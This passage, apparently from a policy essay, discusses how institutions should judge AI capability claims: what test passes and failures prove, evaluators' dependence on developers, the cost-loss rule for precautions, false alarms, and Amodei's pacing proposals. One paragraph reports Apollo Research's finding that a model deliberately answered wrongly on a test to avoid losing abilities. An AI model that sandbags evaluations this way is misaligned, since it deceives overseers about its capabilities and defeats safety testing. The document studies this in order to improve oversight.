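| Belief after a failure | 5% | 14% |

A pass is equally strong evidence with either set-up. A failure with the good set-up nearly rules out the claim, but after a failure with the weak one, the ministry can keep most of its original belief. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that for the October mathematics release, OpenAI mostly gave the model a single prompt for each problem, so the model's roughly 3,600 failures are weak evidence that it couldn't solve those problems.

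Models may also fail on purpose. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with a document explaining that a high score would lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model deliberately gave wrong answers. The situation was artificial, but a model that can recognise a test could in principle do the same in a real evaluation.

A pass is no stronger as evidence than a failure when the claim is about reliability, because repeated failures would refute that claim. A failure is also good evidence when the test used the same tools and budget as the institution will. A tax office that plans to run a model with its default settings doesn't need to know how well the model could perform in expert hands. A security agency does, because attackers will not keep to the default settings, and it should ask evaluators whether the score was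 still rising when the test budget ran out.

### Who lets the evaluators in?

Anyone can pay to test a released model, but evaluators of an unreleased one depend on the developer for access, time and information. TechSpot reported that researchers objected to OpenAI's October papers because they could check the proofs but not the model. The figure of 4,000 attempted problems also comes from OpenAI, so the success rate depends partly on the developer's own claim.

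METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information about the model and required that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and noted that it applied to none of its other reports. The confidential information probably made the evaluation better, but readers could not know whether METR would have been free to publish a damaging version. A developer that dislikes one report can also offer less access for the next.

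Evaluators may also depend on a developer for funding to build a test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the source of Astra's 98%, and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed OpenAI's involvement only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch later admitted that it should have told the contributing mathematicians sooner. It withholds some problems from OpenAI, and the scores Epoch itself measures on those are better evidence than the headline figure.

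In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely its staff could talk to evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

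Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who was right, and a company does need rules about confidential information. But the case matters to anyone who relies on METR's reports, because evaluators learn from a developer's staff which abilities to examine and which results look odd. If the staff become afraid to talk, the evaluators will miss things, and their reports may still look as thorough.

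An official who reads an evaluation should find out how long the evaluators had, which version of the model they used, and whether the developer could change or block the report. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. The European Union's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but the office will need people who can test models as well as the developers can.

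## When should an institution act on a claim it does not yet believe?

People who rely on weather forecasts often have to prepare for something that will probably not happen. A council has to send out its gritting lorries the evening before ice forms, when the forecast may give only a 20% chance of it. It would be foolish to wait until the chance passed 50%.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple method for such decisions, and early versions of it date from the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it as follows. A precaution costs C, which the council pays whether or not the roads freeze. If it does nothing and the roads do freeze, it suffers a loss L. When the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or:

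**p > C/L**

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which a given precaution is worth its cost. Richardson cites estimates of 12.5% for gritting roads in winter, 1–12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 2–5% for protecting orchards. An orchard owner is therefore right to act on a 5% chance of damage, even though they expect to waste the effort nineteen times in twenty.

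Suppose a health ministry hears a claim that a new model can break into hospital networks. Like the ministry in the audit example, it has heard from the developer and a critic, and it now gives the claim a 23% chance of being true. It is considering two precautions, each of which would guard against a separate loss.

| | Keep offline copies of patient records | Replace old network equipment |
|---|---|---|
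| Cost | £10 million | £200 million |
| Loss avoided if the claim is true | £400 million | £400 million |
| Action threshold | 2.5% | 50% |
| Average loss without the precaution | £92 million | £92 million |
| Decision at 23% | Act now | Wait for a test |

If the officials first argued about whether they believed the claim, they would probably get one of these decisions wrong, because believers would take both precautions and doubters would take neither. The rule also makes some disagreements harmless, since an official who gave the claim a 5% chance of being true would make the same two choices as one who gave it 45%.

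Institutions have different thresholds for acting, so they need probabilities from their advisers. Richardson found that a yes-or-no forecast of rain helped only users with thresholds between about 20% and 60%, while a probability forecast helped users across a much wider range. An evaluator who announces only that a model is "dangerous" or "safe" has in effect chosen one threshold for every institution.

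The simple rule assumes that people can quantify the loss and care only about their average costs over many decisions. A small hospital that would have to close after a single attack should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### What is a test worth?

Suppose a laboratory offers to test the model. As in the audit example, a capable model would pass 80% of the time and an incapable one 10%. The model then has a 26% chance of passing. If it passed, the ministry's belief that the model is capable would rise to 70%, and the ministry would replace the equipment. If it failed, that belief would drop to 6%, and the ministry would not replace the equipment.

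| Plan for the equipment | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Replace it now | £200 million |
| Never replace it | £92 million |
| Test, then replace it only after a pass | £71 million |

The last figure consists of £52 million for the equipment (26% of £200 million) and £18 million for cases in which a capable model fails the test and the attack succeeds, allowing for rounding. The test is therefore worth up to £21 million to the ministry, while a perfect test would be worth £46 million.

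The same test is worth nothing for deciding whether to make the offline copies. Even after a failure, the ministry would put the probability that the claim is true at 6%, well above the 2.5% threshold, so it would make the copies anyway. An institution should pay for a test only if at least one possible result would change what it does.

Testing also takes time, and the attack could come before the results. If there is a 10% chance of that when the claim is true, the value of the test falls to about £14 million. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, studied the same problem for weather forecasts. In their example, the organiser of a Saturday event can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel. They show that the organiser needs to know both the current forecast and how much it is likely to change by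 Friday. An official should likewise ask an evaluator when the next results are due and how much they could change the estimate.

### Precautions that only partly work, or that nobody can undo

An institution should count only the part of the loss that a precaution would prevent. If the offline copies would prevent a quarter of the £400 million loss, the threshold for making them rises from 2.5% to 10%. The ministry should still make them, because it puts the probability that the claim is true at 23%. If they would prevent only a tenth, the threshold is 25%, and the ministry should not make them. New equipment that prevented less than half the loss would not be worth £200 million even if the claim were certainly true.

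An institution should be slower to take a permanent precaution than the simple rule suggests. Suppose the ministry could scrap the hospitals' remote-access system for £60 million, again to avoid a loss of £400 million. The threshold is 15%, so at a probability of 23% the ministry should apparently scrap the system today. But if test results are due in a month and an attack before then is unlikely, waiting for them reduces the average cost to £34 million plus the price of the test, because the ministry may learn that it doesn't need to scrap the system. Switching the system off for that month might be better still, if it cost about £1 million.

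Losses can be permanent too. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, so waiting is not automatically the cautious choice.

### What false alarms cost

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and doctors identified a strain that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole American population. The virus never spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it.

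In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the US health department, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg concluded that officials had tied the decision to make a vaccine to the decision to use it, though they could have made the two separately. Making the vaccine was expensive but reversible, while injecting it into healthy people was irreversible. One adviser had asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the doses instead of using them, but nobody settled the question. Supporters of immediate vaccination had a serious argument, since influenza can spread faster than clinics can vaccinate. But the case for producing the vaccine was much stronger than the case for using it before a second outbreak.

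A false alarm can also divert attention from existing harms, as Nordmann feared in the debate over nanotechnology. The evidence for this is mixed at best. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which reading about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. That is reassuring about public concern, but a regulator with twelve inspectors has less time for other risks whenever it assigns one of them to a false alarm.

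Repeated false alarms may teach people to ignore warnings. American tornado warnings offer the best evidence because about three-quarters are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false, after adjusting for storm strength and other factors. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12–29% more deaths.

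Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take protective action.

Simmons and Sutter's result deserves somewhat more weight on how dangerous false alarms are, because they counted casualties, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. The surveys also covered counties where the share of false warnings averaged nearly 90%, so they offer little evidence about the effect of a low share. Other research that Lim and colleagues review is mixed. One study found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms damaged trust in the weather service, so a forecaster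 cannot protect public trust just by warning less often.

### What a miss costs

In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the defences were designed for less than six. The engineers had used a 2002 estimate by a government panel that a large tsunami-producing earthquake had about a 20% chance of occurring somewhere along the offshore trench within 30 years. TEPCO's managers doubted that estimate and asked a society of civil engineers to study the matter. On 11 March 2011, before the company had added any protection, a wave of about the calculated height flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

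A higher sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen, and the government later put the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion. Even a 100-billion-yen wall would have had a threshold of about 0.5%. But the wall would have taken around four years to build, so it might not have been ready in time. The real earthquake also differed from the one in the calculation, so the wall might have worked only partly. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have been quicker and cheaper.

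The managers were reasonable to commission a study before building the wall, but they were wrong to take no cheap precautions while they waited. Japanese judges have disagreed about whether even that was negligent. A Tokyo court found former executives liable in 2022, but a higher court reversed the judgment in 2025 because it did not think the executives had enough reason to expect the wave. The case looks simpler in hindsight than it was, since engineers also predict dangerous waves that never come.

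### Must evidence come before regulation?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), prepared by nearly 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems can gain abilities quickly, so governments may have to choose precautions before much evidence exists. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave no time to prepare. The dilemma is hardest when people treat "acting" as one decision. The health ministry's two precautions had different thresholds, so it could take one and wait on the other.

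Some critics want regulators to wait until the evidence is stronger. A commentary in Lawfare, a website on law and security, objects that most US state AI bills try to regulate in advance, "often based on hypothetical concerns". The objection is reasonable when the rules are detailed and the systems they cover may soon look quite different. Such rules cost money, and legislatures rarely repeal them.

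*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof can prevent anyone from gathering the proof. Suppose a government waits for evidence of danger before it requires developers to report dangerous test results. If that evidence is in the unreported results, the government will never see it. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's years of calling for more research while resisting regulation.

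Their argument is strong for rules that produce information, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, because these cost relatively little and improve every later decision. The argument is much weaker for a ban, because the threshold for imposing one would be high. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, want policy to rest on a scientific understanding of risk, so they too ask for more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm.

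A search for evidence must be able to produce results that the people who ordered it did not want. Lawfare quotes Amodei as writing that the search must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". If an agency publishes only the frightening results, its reports will have a likelihood ratio close to one, like those of any other interested party.

### Resilience, and the danger of a bubble

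In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They recommend building resilience, society's ability to absorb harm from any source and recover from it, through measures such as stronger computer security, protection for whistleblowers and better incident reporting.

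Resilience measures do well under the cost-loss rule because each can protect against several dangers. If ordinary criminals or a fire had a 10% chance of destroying the patient records, the offline copies would be worth £10 million even if the claim about the model were false. The ministry could then make that decision without settling the claim.

How much protection resilience offers depends mainly on how quickly a danger arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions will adapt is reasonable if capabilities spread slowly. Hospitals adopt technology slowly, but a criminal can start using a model the day it is released. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could also kill large numbers of people before any recovery began. Resilience is therefore a good place to start, but institutions still have to decide which further precautions are worth having.

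Other critics think the AI investment bubble is more dangerous than AI itself. The technology writer Ed Zitron (2025) argued in *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* that much of the US stock market depended on a few companies' spending on AI chips, although AI services earned little profit. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 of a growing risk of a sharp fall in share prices, especially those of AI companies. On this view, officials who repeat alarming claims about AI add to the danger by helping to inflate the bubble.

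A crash would cause its own losses and calls for its own precautions, such as checking whether banks could survive one. It could happen even if the claim about hospital networks is true. But the critics are right that some preparations expose a government to a crash more than others do. A government that prepares for AI by signing a ten-year contract with an AI company loses heavily if the company collapses, while one that prepares by copying its records does not.

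### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

If the loss is large enough, C/L becomes so small that almost any precaution passes. Suppose a consultant tells the ministry that AI could destroy £400 trillion of wealth. A £10 million precaution would then have a threshold of one in 40 million, and no honest official could swear the probability was lower than that. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who promises to use magic to repay the contents of his victim's wallet many times over, and who raises the offer whenever the victim doubts him.

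The objection works against anyone who puts an invented loss into the formula, but a careful user can answer it. The ministry should count only the loss that this precaution would prevent, and a consultant who cannot explain how £10 million would save the economy has given no reason to put that loss above zero. The size of the consultant's number is no evidence for it either, since the consultant could just as easily have said £4 trillion or £4,000 trillion. Precautions can also have extreme consequences. Banning a defensive tool might cause the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent, so an official who considers remote possibilities on one side has to consider them on the other.

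The ministry should also check whether it could afford to approve every claim with equally good support. If a thousand consultants could each tell a similar story, approving them all would cost £10 billion. The ministry should rank the claims by evidence and pay for the best few, or pay for research that would show which claims are stronger.

None of this justifies ignoring small probabilities that are supported by evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century is very small, but astronomers can estimate it from craters and orbits. The US government paid for a search, and by 2011 NASA had found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide. None was on course to hit the Earth in the foreseeable future, so the search removed most of the worry.

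Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have no such record. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. They are certainly too unreliable to justify a precaution that is worth taking only if the chance is above 1%, because the two groups would disagree about whether to take it. A precaution that is worth taking at any chance above 0.1% is easier to defend because both groups would take it, but someone would still have to show that it reduced the risk.

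### A procedure that an office could run

Most of this needs little more than a register of claims that somebody keeps up to date. An entry for the hospital claim might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can break into hospital networks |
| Meaning that matters here | At least one success, without human help, against normal defences |
| Resolution criterion | An independent laboratory makes ten attempts on a copy of a real network by 1 March |
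| Belief | 23% |
| Action taken | Offline copies of records, £10 million |
| Trigger | One success: order new equipment within 30 days |
| Expiry | 1 June, or the release of a stronger model if sooner |

An institution can use an if-then commitment as its trigger for acting. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these as promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a particular ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about whether the ability will appear can still agree on the promise, because a sceptic expects never to have to act on it. The swine flu programme had no such trigger for moving from stockpiling to vaccination.

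A trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If new equipment takes nine months to install, the ministry should act before a model can defeat a well-defended hospital, perhaps when one succeeds against an undefended network. OpenAI's results on the British institute's hardest network jumped within a few months, so warning periods may be short. The ministry should also name the person who must act and set aside the money in advance, because an official who has to secure a budget after the trigger will lose much of the response time.

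Reassuring statements need an expiry date as much as alarming ones do. Even a report of failure that follows Bowman's rule and describes the model needs one, and nobody should repeat it after that date without checking it again. Precautions need a review date for the same reason.

Every year the office should score its old judgements. If it gave about 40 claims a probability near 23%, roughly nine should have turned out to be true. If 20 did, it has been discounting too heavily, and if only two did, too lightly. It also has to test some of the claims it dismissed, because otherwise it will find its false alarms but not its misses. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) goes further and judges forecasts by the decisions they support in farming, civil protection and renewable energy. An office could do this by adding up what it spent on precautions it did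 not need and what it lost by failing to take precautions it did need.

Managers should not treat every false alarm as a mistake. The ministry gives the claim about hospitals a 23% chance of being true, so it should expect claims like this to be false about three times in four, and it should still make the copies every time. If it punishes officials whose precautions prove unnecessary, they will soon stop proposing any.

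### Amodei's proposals as a test case

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a US law for the most advanced AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) summarises Amodei's five principles. Amodei was most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he said that models could not yet do this on their own but might be able to "in the near future". Congress therefore has to consider precautions against an ability that does not yet exist.

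| Principle | Requirement | Type of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever training or internal use of a new model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Gathers evidence |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine models and can block training or release | Gathers evidence, with a costly power attached |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the companies with access like an employee's | Gathers evidence |
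| Speed limit | Wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Temporary delay |
| Pacing | Block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | If-then commitment |

Even a legislator who thinks AI self-improvement is unlikely would have good reason to want risk assessments and embedded evaluators. They cost little compared with the companies' other spending, Congress could repeal them, and they would produce the evidence that both sides of the argument say they want. Blocking a model is much more expensive, so testers should need stronger evidence to block one than to ask for documents.

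The speed limit is harder to judge. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that the evaluator METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a company finished a stronger model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of that time, though older models could keep helping with research. That is a substantial but temporary drawback. The law's benefit depends on what evaluators can learn about a model in 60 days, and it would be small if they spent that time waiting for access.

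Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop altogether, writes that the offer is so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. Fourteen days is about 8% of a six-month interval, so the wait is more useful as a test of the procedure than as protection. Anthropic gave up more by delaying the training of its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

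The pacing rule has the right form, but its value depends on details that are hard to write. Somebody has to decide which ability counts, how to measure it and what a "matching" gain in safety would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI plan for specifying the limits on state law in much more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the measuring. Without those details, a threshold only postpones the argument. Amodei at least does not ask for the same limits on the states. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on that but calls Anthropic's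 safety standards "woefully inadequate".

Objections to a proposal's author carry less weight than objections to its contents. Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason to keep Anthropic from choosing the testers or setting the thresholds, but not to reject outside testing, which would reduce the public's dependence on Anthropic's word.

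*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", on the familiar ground that fixed costs weigh most heavily on small companies. According to Parekh's summary, the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers this objection. But the exemption has a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

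Another option for Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours it. The bill would license independent organisations to check whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. It would leave the technical standards out of the statute, which makes them easier to update as models change but gives the licensed organisations a great deal of discretion.

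VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. All of these plans require people who can test advanced models, and such people are scarce. A government could start hiring and training them before any bill passed, and would still have work for them if every bill failed.
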